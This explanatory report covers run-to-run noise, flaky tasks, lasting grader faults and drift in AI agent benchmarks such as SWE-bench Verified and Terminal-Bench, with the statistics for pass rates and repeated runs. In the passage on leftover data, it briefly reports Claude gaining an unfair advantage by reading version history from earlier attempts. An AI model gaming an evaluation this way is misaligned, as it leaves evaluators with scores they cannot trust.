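# Nondeterministic environments and flaky results in benchmarks of AI agents

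## How an AI agent is tested, and what can differ between two runs

An AI agent is a language model plus a scaffold, a program that gives the model prompts and tools and runs its actions in a loop. Developers and outside evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks such as repairing a bug, changing a flight booking or configuring a server. Each task has an environment, which is everything the agent acts on (such as a container, a website, a database or a simulated customer), and a grader, which is the tests, rules or judge model that determine whether the attempt passed. Another program, the harness, starts environments, runs agents, records what happens and calls the grader. One attempt at one task is a run, and the full record of a run is its trajectory.

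The same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Some of that variation comes from the model, whose output is partly random, and some comes from the environment in which the agent is tested. The agent's score is affected by both.

### One coding task, from container to verdict

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects, each paired with the change that resolved it. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human developers checked. One of these tasks concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Django's Paginator class splits a long list into pages, and the agent must add a method that lets programmers loop over those pages directly.

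The harness first starts a container, an isolated working copy of an operating system with the project and its packages installed. Some runs fail at this step. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, reports that a few containers were so heavy that they exceeded the start-up time limit before any agent could enter. On other images, the package manager failed, so the harness could not install the agent's own software. This stopped agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI but did not affect Terminus-2, which needs only a working shell. An infrastructure error, a failure caused by the systems around the agent, can therefore affect some agents and not others.

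Evaluators sometimes drop tasks that cause this kind of problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up that leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks, typically because the tests need a network connection or the package versions conflict. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5. The effect on the total score is probably small. Epoch AI calculates that removing its 16 tasks would lower GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

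In Epoch AI's version, the agent gets the same prompt in every run, containing the issue text, the tools, the token budget and an instruction not to change the tests. When a task involves a conversation, the agent's input varies between runs. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a second language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, following a script that the agent never sees. The shop's database responds to a given command in the same way every time, but the customer's wording differs in each run. The designers revised the scripts until they believed that only one final state of the database could be right, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for remaining ambiguity. Simulated customers still make mistakes, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how to detect these mistakes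 in trajectories from the airline tasks.

The agent then works in a loop: the model writes some reasoning and a command, the environment executes the command, and the output goes into the model's next prompt. For each token (a word or part of one) that the model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible option, and the server draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the server should always pick the most likely token, but rounding in its arithmetic can still change the result when two tokens are almost equally likely.

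*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes an example of this on the Django task. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. The first run then continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class, and the second with a plan to check the Django source code. The first run searched a single file whose path it had assumed, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. The example shows how a small difference can grow, though the first run might still have passed after diverging at token 94.

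Memory and processor time also matter during the loop. Container software guarantees each container a certain amount of memory and kills it at a hard limit. If an operator sets both to the same value, a brief spike in memory use is enough to end a run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* gives an example from Terminal-Bench, another benchmark of command-line work, in which the agent must fit a statistical model. Some AI models first install the standard Python data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before the agent starts writing the solution, while others program the mathematics from scratch and stay well below the limit.

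Time limits have a similar effect, because a slow connection to the model leaves the agent fewer steps before the cut-off. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day and suspected traffic on the model's servers, but did not measure the effect. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets a flat limit of eight hours per task, which frontier models rarely reach. Open network access also causes variation, because a download can fail or deliver a newer package than it did last month. Data left over from earlier runs can raise a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from previous attempts.

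The loop stops when the agent submits its work or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. The grader usually checks the state of the environment at that point. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the grader looks for the reservation in the database.

For the Django task, the harness turns the agent's changes into a patch, applies it to the project and runs the project's tests. The main evidence comes from tests that fail without the human developers' fix and pass with it. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* sorts the results into resolved tasks, unresolved tasks and errors, where the harness could not produce a verdict because a patch did not apply, a container did not start or the run timed out. The harness also counts likely infrastructure failures and "ambiguous failures", which could be caused by either the environment or the patch. Both are included in the unresolved and error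 totals, so they don't reduce the denominator. Running the grader twice under the same run name does not check its consistency, because the harness stores verdicts by task and run name and returns the old verdict even for a different patch.

The grader can also vary by itself. Kirgis and colleagues list judge models that give different verdicts on the same submission, matching rules that reject harmless differences, and reference answers that change after the benchmark's release.

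### Flaky tests and flaky tasks

Software engineers call a test flaky if it both passes and fails on unchanged code. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues) describes one from the database project HBase that started a server, waited two seconds and then checked that the server was online. The test failed when the server took longer to start. Flaky tests are a small minority but take up a lot of attention. At Google, about 63,000 of 4.2 million tests had a flaky run in a given week, according to *Where do our flaky tests come from?* (Listfield, 2017). *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022), a review of 651 articles, states that a test gives useful feedback only if it has the same outcome every time it runs on the same code.

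A task in an agent benchmark is flaky if its verdict changes between runs even though the work being graded is the same. One could check the Django task by grading the same patch ten times. If the patch passed sometimes and failed other times, the task would be flaky.

Running the agent ten times is a different experiment because it yields ten patches. If six of them work and four break the file, the tests can have given the correct result every time. The variation then comes from the agent's choices rather than a faulty test, and a future user would want to know about it. If an evaluator distrusted every task with mixed results, as a software team might distrust every test that flips, they would throw out the tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, which best separate one agent from another.

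The distinction is not always this clear, even in ordinary software. Of the fixes for flaky tests that Luo and colleagues studied, 24% changed the program under test, and 94% of those repaired a real bug in it. Listfield warns that ignoring a flaky test in such a case means ignoring a bug in production. There are many borderline cases with agents. For example, a container may crash during a heavy installation because of both the operator's resource limit and the agent's choice of packages. Yao and colleagues expect a good agent to cope with changes in the customer's wording, but someone comparing two models might prefer to keep the wording fixed.

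### Noise, lasting faults and drift

Random noise is variation between runs when nothing in the set-up has changed, such as when a memory spike happens to kill one container in twenty. Averaging over runs reduces this noise. But a crash can only turn a pass into a failure, so the average understates how often the agent would pass without crashes. If an agent passes 60% of its intact runs and loses 5% of all runs to random crashes, its average will approach 57%, not 60%, as the evaluator adds runs. Averaging also works best when runs are independent, and Anthropic points out that they are not independent if many fail because of the same shortage of memory.

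A lasting fault is a defect in a task or grader that gives the same wrong verdict every time. Terminal-Bench (2026), in the notes to version 2.1 of its benchmark, describes a task called query-optimize whose instructions specified PostgreSQL while the tests expected output in a different database language, Spark SQL. An agent that follows the instructions fails every run, so repeating the task doesn't correct the error, and the steady zero looks like a very precise measurement. Anthropic advises treating a 0% pass rate over many attempts by a frontier model as a probable sign of a broken task.

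Drift is a change in verdicts over time caused by changes in websites, packages, images or test lists. Terminal-Bench froze its container images, but its tasks also had internet access, and it found nine tasks whose external dependencies had changed since the benchmark was built. Ten runs in one afternoon will not reveal drift. Averaging runs from before and after a change does not correct for it, because the average combines results from two different tests.

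### Pass rates and their standard error

Three measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, pass@k the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all *k* succeed. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual estimator for pass@k, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where one good attempt in five is little comfort. Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks and the evaluator runs each of them *m* times. A task with *c* successes gets the values below, and the benchmark's figure is the average of those values over all *N* tasks:

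$$\text{pass@}1=\frac{c}{m}$$

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *m*. The numerator is the number of those choices that contain only failures (for pass@k) or only successes (for pass^k).

Suppose an agent runs one task 10 times and succeeds 6 times, and *k* = 5. There are 252 ways to pick five of the runs. Only four runs failed, so every pick includes a success and pass@5 is exactly 1. Six picks consist entirely of successes, so pass^5 is 6/252, or about 2.4%. Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed 60% straight into the formula for independent attempts gives a biased estimate of pass@k. On average, that estimate is too low and, by the same reasoning, the corresponding estimate of pass^k is too high.

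| *k* | pass@k, estimator | pass@k, shortcut | pass^k, estimator | pass^k, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 84.0% | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 93.6% | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.0% | 2.4% | 7.8% |

An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate in a single case. A seventh success would have raised the pass^5 estimate from 2.4% to 8.3%, and a pass@5 estimate of 1 does not mean that the agent can never fail five times in a row. Pass^k also penalizes agents for infrastructure failures. If random crashes ruin 5% of runs, an otherwise flawless agent has a pass^5 of only 77%.

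The standard error says how far an estimated pass rate is likely to stray from the true one. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the simple version for an observed pass rate *p*:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{Nm}}$$

For one run of a 500-task benchmark and a score of 60%, this is 2.2 percentage points, which makes a 95% interval of about 4.3 points either way. With ten runs of every task it falls to 0.7 points. The formula treats all 5,000 results as independent, however, and ten attempts at the same task are not like attempts at ten tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore also split the variance of the score in two:

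$$\text{Var}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nm}$$

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks, which differ in difficulty, and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term. If an agent always passes the same 300 tasks and always fails the other 200, it scores 60% every time. The last nine of ten runs add no information, yet the error estimate from the simple formula still falls from 2.2 points to 0.7. Rerunning would not change the 60% score on those 500 tasks, but as an estimate for other tasks of the same sort, it is still uncertain by 2.2 points.

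### Where the views part

Bjarnason and colleagues argue that one run per task is too noisy to support claims of a two- or three-point improvement. Others worry more about lasting faults in the tasks themselves. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. Researchers also disagree about whether evaluators should remove variation by fixing hardware and limits, or keep it and measure how well agents cope. Much of the disagreement is factual, about how much servers, simulators and live websites change scores, and whether anyone can reliably detect a flaky task or trace a failed run to its cause. The rest is about practice, mainly whether to retry, remove or count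 a crashed run, and whether a wrong verdict does more harm when the test is about safety.

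## The view that single-run scores are too noisy for small comparisons

Many published agent scores come from running each task once. A developer might change the scaffold, rerun the benchmark, see the score rise from 31% to 33%, and report an improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues argue that such a gain may be luck, and they measured how much single-run scores vary by chance.

### Ten runs of twelve configurations

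They tested three models with openly available weights: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents), and the much larger Devstral-2. Each model was tested in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. In each scaffold, it ran at temperature 0 and at a recommended higher temperature. Ten runs of each of the twelve configurations on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified produced 60,000 trajectories. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each configuration's scores across its ten runs.

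| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

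Across ten identical runs of each configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, for example, scored between 28.8% and 32.4% at its recommended temperature. Someone who compared only its worst and best runs would see a 3.6-point improvement even though nothing had changed.

The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points somewhat overstates the problem, because it compares the highest and lowest scores from ten runs. The standard deviation, which had a median of 1.5 points, is a fairer measure. If scores follow a normal distribution with that spread, two single runs of the same agent will differ by at least two points about a third of the time, and by at least three points about one time in six. Chance differences of this size are still common enough to undermine a claimed gain of two or three points.

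Setting the temperature to 0 left the standard deviation unchanged or raised it in all six pairs. DeepSWE-preview also lost 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, so an evaluator who chose temperature 0 for stability would have measured a much weaker agent.

Bjarnason and colleagues also located the first token where two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. The first difference always came within the first 1% of the trajectory. After that, each run continues from its own text, as the two runs of the Django task did.

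At token 5, and probably at token 56, the agent is still writing its first response and the environment has not returned anything. The first difference between a typical pair of runs therefore comes from the model and the server it runs on. The environment may add variation later, but the experiment reran everything together, so the environment's share can't be measured from its results. Measuring it would require grading the same patch repeatedly, or changing only the hardware limits, as Anthropic's engineers did.

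### How many runs a comparison needs

If an evaluator runs two agents *n* times each on the same benchmark, and single-run scores have standard deviation σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). To limit false alarms to 5%, the evaluator treats a difference as real only if it exceeds *z*₁ standard errors, where *z*₁ = 1.96.

If the true difference, δ, were exactly at that threshold, the observed difference would fall short of it half the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. Call this second multiplier *z*₂. The requirement is therefore

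$$\delta \ge (z_1+z_2)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{2(z_1+z_2)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The factor 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² is 2 × 2.80², or about 15.7. With σ = 1.5 and δ = 2, the formula gives 15.7 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, or 9 runs of each agent after rounding up. With δ = 1, it gives 35.3, or 36 runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Both results and the other entries below match those of Bjarnason and colleagues. The other entries use the smallest, median and largest standard deviations from their experiment.

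| True difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

The formula also implies that with one run of each agent and σ = 1.5, the true difference must be about 5.9 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

The small numbers in the table are too low, because the formula assumes that the evaluator already knows σ. One run gives no information about it and two runs give very little. The evaluator also can't safely use a value from someone else's experiment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the published spread is "not a universal constant" and advises estimating it locally. The spread depends partly on the number of tasks. A benchmark with 100 tasks of the same mix would have a σ of about 3.4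 instead of 1.5, and detecting a two-point gain would take 45 runs instead of 9.

Noise is most serious for a team that cares about one task of its own. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then scored each resulting program on a million flights the agents never saw. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs (0.0107 on their accuracy measure) was larger than the whole spread between the averages of the six pairings (0.0095). When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that distinguishing between agents would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

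The grader contributed almost nothing to this spread. When the researchers retrained a delivered program from scratch, its score changed by no more than about 0.0002 in the cases they checked. The rest of the spread came from the agent, the model and the company's servers running it, whose load and software version the researchers could not control.

### Rerunning the same tasks and drawing new ones

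All these calculations concern how much the score would vary if the same agent repeated the same tasks. They leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. People often confuse the two, partly because both are written as a "±" after a percentage.

For a single agent's score, rerunning the same tasks usually introduces less uncertainty than drawing new ones, because the agent passes or fails most tasks consistently. If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, that task contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance between runs. The contribution is 0.25 for a task the agent passes half the time and zero for one it always passes or always fails. The results for Devstral-2 in nano-agent imply that in five attempts it would pass about 49% of the tasks every time, fail about 24% every time, and have mixed results on the remaining 27%. Even tasks with consistent results contribute to the uncertainty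 from drawing new tasks, because a new draw can change the mix of easy and hard ones.

The published figures are enough to estimate both effects. For one run of 500 tasks at 63.5%, the simple standard error formula gives a combined uncertainty of 2.2 points. The measured standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points. Subtracting the squares and taking the square root leaves about 1.9 points for the choice of tasks. Averaging ten runs would therefore reduce the rerun part from 1.1 to 0.35 points, but the total only from 2.2 to 1.9. The two effects can also be equal. The same calculation gives 1.5 points for each with DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, which had more tasks that it solved in some runs and failed in others.

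Newer models show the same pattern. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven frontier models five times each on 100 coding tasks with partial credit. The models' 95% intervals were ±0.4 to ±1.9 points for rerunning the same tasks and ±3.3 to ±5.5 points for drawing new ones. The paper concludes that rerunning the agents "barely moves the scores", but its rerun intervals are for an average of five runs. For a single run they would be √5 times as wide, up to ±4.2 points for Claude Opus 5.5, which is close to its task interval of ±4.7. The narrowest rerun interval, ±0.4 for Claude Fable 5.1, was probably too narrow by chance. That model's scores on the same task had an average standard deviation of 17 points, the highest of the seven, which should give an interval of at least ±1.5.

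Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each under two prompts. They calculated that even unlimited reruns would narrow the uncertainty interval for scores on new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The models wrote each program in a single step at a low temperature, so agents that take many steps may gain more from repetition.

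Most people use benchmarks to compare agents, and repeated runs make those comparisons more precise. If two agents attempt the same tasks and find the same ones hard, an unusually difficult set lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference, but luck in individual runs does not cancel out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models task by task and found that noise from rerunning the models usually exceeded noise from the choice of tasks in the difference between them. For two versions of a model derived from the same checkpoint, the task noise on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of the rerun noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, matching the tasks and averaging over many runs lowered the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

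Repeated runs help most when a developer compares two versions of the same agent, the situation Bjarnason and colleagues have in mind. They help less when the agents have different strengths. In the experiment by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, but their scores on individual tasks were only moderately correlated. Even with five runs of each model and a task-by-task comparison, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to +9.7 points. Settling which model was better at such tasks in general would have required more tasks rather than more reruns.

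### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting how the variance divides between tasks and runs alongside every score. Their measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which psychologists and medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

Here σ_b² and σ_w² are again the variances between tasks and between runs. The ICC is 1 if each task gives the same result on every run, and 0 if all tasks are equally hard and results differ only by chance. By a common convention, values above 0.75 indicate good reliability and values below 0.5 indicate poor reliability.

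Agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, answered each question in GAIA and FRAMES 64 times. GAIA questions require reasoning and tools, and come in three levels of difficulty. FRAMES questions require facts from several documents. The last column of the table is calculated from the published ICC and variance between tasks.

| Questions | Agent | Accuracy | ICC | Variance between runs (σ_w²) |
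|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES (50 questions) | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.09 |

On the hardest GAIA questions, 70% of the variance in GPT-4o's results came from differences between attempts at the same question. The estimate of the intraclass correlation coefficient stabilized after 8 to 16 attempts on the easier levels and after about 32 on the hardest.

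Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) also rises. That rule seems wrong, because the ICC depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty as well as on the agent's consistency. On GAIA level 3, the ICC doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which they interpret as a gain in consistency, but the variance between runs also doubled. The ICC rose because GPT-4o had failed almost everything, while GPT-5 solved some questions reliably and not others. An agent that passed each task 95% of the time would have an ICC of zero, although most users would call it dependable. The variance between runs is more useful than the ICC for deciding how many times to repeat a benchmark.

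That variance also has sources other than the agent's own choices. The agents searched the live web, the researchers counted timeouts and tool errors as wrong answers, and they did not check whether the judge model graded consistently. A low ICC could therefore come from any of these.

With a fixed number of attempts, adding tasks reduces the standard error more than repeating them. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each. Repeats become worthwhile once the benchmark has no tasks left, or when adding a task takes much more time or money than running another attempt.

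An average variance can hide a lot of instability in individual tasks. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user. They ran each of these 32 test points five times with GLM-5.1. The agent passed the mechanical checks every time on 15 points, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. They call these 16 points flaky, although the agent did new work in each run.

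Their overall quality index nevertheless had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. The index averages the pass rate with five scores from judge models, which varied much less. If each test point keeps its pass rate from the five runs, the overall pass rate for a single run will have a standard deviation of about six points. A developer who used one run's pass rate to decide whether a change had damaged the agent would often get the wrong answer.

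### Cost, and gaps too large to need repeats

Repeated runs are expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many agents under a common procedure, spent roughly $40,000 on nine benchmarks with one run per configuration. On a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, the median cost was $3.26 per task. At that price, running two agents nine times each on all 500 tasks would cost about $29,000. Detecting a one-point gain would take 36 runs of each agent and cost about $117,000.

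Bjarnason and colleagues accept that this is a problem for academic groups like their own, but reply that decisions based on noise cost more in the end. That may be true for a company choosing a model for millions of users, but it is less convincing for a researcher who cannot pay for the runs.

A better reply is that evaluators can choose which runs to repeat. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimated that running its whole experiment three times would cost about $7,500. It repeated all eight baseline settings to measure the noise, then nine of the 24 settings that used its own methods, and ran the other 15 once. Some benchmarks already include repeated attempts. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task, and DeepSWE, a coding benchmark unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview, uses four.

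Evaluators can also save money by dropping uninformative tasks. Ndzomga kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings. In the hardest test, where the new agents used a scaffold not involved in choosing the tasks, the smaller set still ranked about 90% of agent pairs correctly. The other 10% were probably mostly pairs with similar scores, though, so the method saves the least on small comparisons, where noise matters most.

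Conn (2026), in *DeltaSelect*, tried to make frequent comparisons affordable by finding DeepSWE tasks that are informative after a single run. Conn repeatedly drew one published run per agent and checked how well the result on each task correlated with the agents' full scores. Only 22 of the 113 tasks kept a correlation of at least 0.5 in 95% of the draws. Conn then used a small set of selected tasks to improve an agent's instructions, at a total cost of $27.86 for 13 evaluations. With the final instructions, the agent cost 58% less to run, a statistically significant saving (*p* = 0.008). It also scored 5.9 points higher, but that difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.33).

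The other objection is that only small differences need repeated runs, and this is correct. By the calculation above, one run of each agent is enough for a ten-point difference. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other, and chance could not plausibly reverse that order.

The top entries on many leaderboards now differ by small margins. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points in September 2024 and 3.6 points two years later. Their test could reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more, so it could not separate any of the later ten. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, compared neighbouring entries among the top thirty task by task and could not separate any of the 29 pairs. The typical pair had scores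 one task apart, but on 61 tasks one entry succeeded and the other failed. With that many differing results, a lead needs to be about 15 tasks, or three points, to be distinguishable from chance.

On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks, the same method separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs of agents. This is partly because those agents were much further apart in ability, so the result does not show that extra tasks alone would separate the leaders on SWE-bench Verified.

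An evaluator who cannot run enough trials or tasks can still avoid a false ranking. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) recommends deciding in advance the smallest improvement that would justify switching agents, and leaving the comparison unresolved if the budget runs out before the results are clear.

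## The view that lasting faults matter more than noise

Researchers who audit benchmarks tend to worry more about lasting faults, which extra runs cannot average out, than about random noise. Their best evidence is that graders almost always give the same result when they rescore unchanged work, while fixing faulty tasks has changed some agents' scores by more than ten points. The evidence on rankings is more mixed, because noise and fixes have mostly left the broad order of agents unchanged but have sometimes reordered agents with close scores.

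### Regrading the Darwin Gödel Machine's patches

In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran the grader repeatedly on a fixed set of patches to find out how much variation comes from the grader alone. The patches came from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests each new version on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its developers published 6,006 results from 245 versions.

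Ding and colleagues selected 1,929 of these results, each one version's patch for one task. They ran the tests on each patch three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of one core. With four cores, only two patches received mixed verdicts, both for the same task in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. Cutting the processor time changed the majority verdict for only those two patches.

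Two in 1,929 is about 0.1%. That is far below the 27% of tasks on which Devstral-2 would have mixed results if it wrote five new patches. On tasks like these, the grader probably adds very little to the variation between runs. The result may not hold for other graders, because all the patches were for three Python projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy). It also doesn't cover any effects the environment has while the agent is still working.

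Lasting differences were more common than random ones. For 23 patches, all six runs gave the opposite verdict to the one in the archive.

| Patches | Project | Why the verdict differed from the archive |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Astropy | The list of required tests had changed |
| 9 | Sphinx | The tests fetch a web page, and the new runs were offline |
| 7 | Django | Unknown |

The seven Django patches passed all 42 runs. When one of the researchers repeated the experiment on a second machine, the same patches failed all 42 runs, with database errors like those in the archive. An evaluator using only one of the machines would have seen consistent verdicts and had no reason to doubt them.

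The Astropy task was already known to be faulty. In *Beyond Final Code*, Chen, Ma and Jiang (2026) found that SWE-bench marked all eight leading coding agents they studied as failures on this task, although the agents' patches passed every test. The maintainers confirmed the bug. By October 2026, the faulty entry was gone from one public copy of the dataset but remained in the copy that the Darwin Gödel Machine loads.

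Ding and colleagues also graded the patches in rebuilt container images for the same tasks. The majority verdict changed for 16 patches, or 0.83%. Eight of these, all for Astropy, went from failing every run to passing every run. The old and new images contained different versions of pytest, the program that runs the tests, but the researchers did not establish whether this was the cause.

None of these changes affected the two conclusions that Ding and colleagues checked. The best version of the agent was still the one that had solved 100 of 200 tasks, and the full system still ranked above a variant that could not improve itself (23 of 59 tasks) and one with a more restricted search (14 of 60).

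But both conclusions had wide margins. The best version was 13 tasks ahead of the next, and reversing the order of the top two variants would have taken at least seven changed verdicts in the right places. The 23 changed verdicts were more than enough for that, so the ranking held partly because of which verdicts changed. Almost all of them concerned versions of the full system, and for the best version the gains and losses cancelled out. A lead of one or two tasks would have been a much harder test. The experiment also kept the history of the search fixed, so it can't show whether a different verdict early in the search would have led the system to develop other versions.

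### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, checks by AI models and attempts to exploit its tasks before release, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. Buchanan and colleagues examined all 89 tasks and repaired 28, some of which had more than one defect. In 16 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. Twelve depended on something external that had changed (the release notes counted nine), and eight had too little memory, processor time or other resources.

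They then ran 19 agents on the old and new versions. Five tasks accounted for 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. The table shows these five and the task whose pass rate fell the most.

| Task | Pass rate before repair | Pass rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
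| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

On the first five tasks, agents had often produced valid solutions that the old tests rejected. On overfull-hbox, a broken build had left the grader with nothing to compare the output against, so it accepted work that the repaired grader rejects. The published pass rates imply an average gain of about 4.2 points across all 89 tasks, with the five tasks contributing 3.4 of those points.

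Terminal-Bench reports that the largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Because the 12.1-point gain was the largest of 19 changes, it probably includes some luck, but luck can't explain most of it. If the spread between runs shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, the difference between two single runs of an 89-task benchmark would have a standard deviation of about five points.

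The order of the agents changed much less than their scores. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979), where 1 would mean an identical order. No agent moved more than three places.

A simple model helps to explain this. Suppose a fraction *f* of the tasks reject every solution, and agents A and B pass fractions *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> of the remaining tasks. The difference between their observed scores is

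$$(1-f)\,p_A-(1-f)\,p_B=(1-f)(p_A-p_B)$$

Tasks that reject every solution lower two agents' scores and narrow the gap between them, but can't reverse their order. If 30% of tasks have this fault, agents that would score 80% and 70% on a sound benchmark score 56% and 49%. Tasks that accept every solution also narrow the gap, but they raise both scores.

Lasting faults make the problem of random noise somewhat worse, because a narrower gap takes more runs to detect. The faulty tasks add no variation between runs, which offsets part of this effect, so the number of runs needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). With *f* at 30%, a comparison that would have needed nine runs of each agent needs 13.

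Faults can change the agents' ranking only if they affect some agents more than others, as some faults in Terminal-Bench did. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs mostly helped agents that could solve hard tasks. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that the broad ranking is stable but that comparisons between closely ranked agents can depend on the benchmark version.

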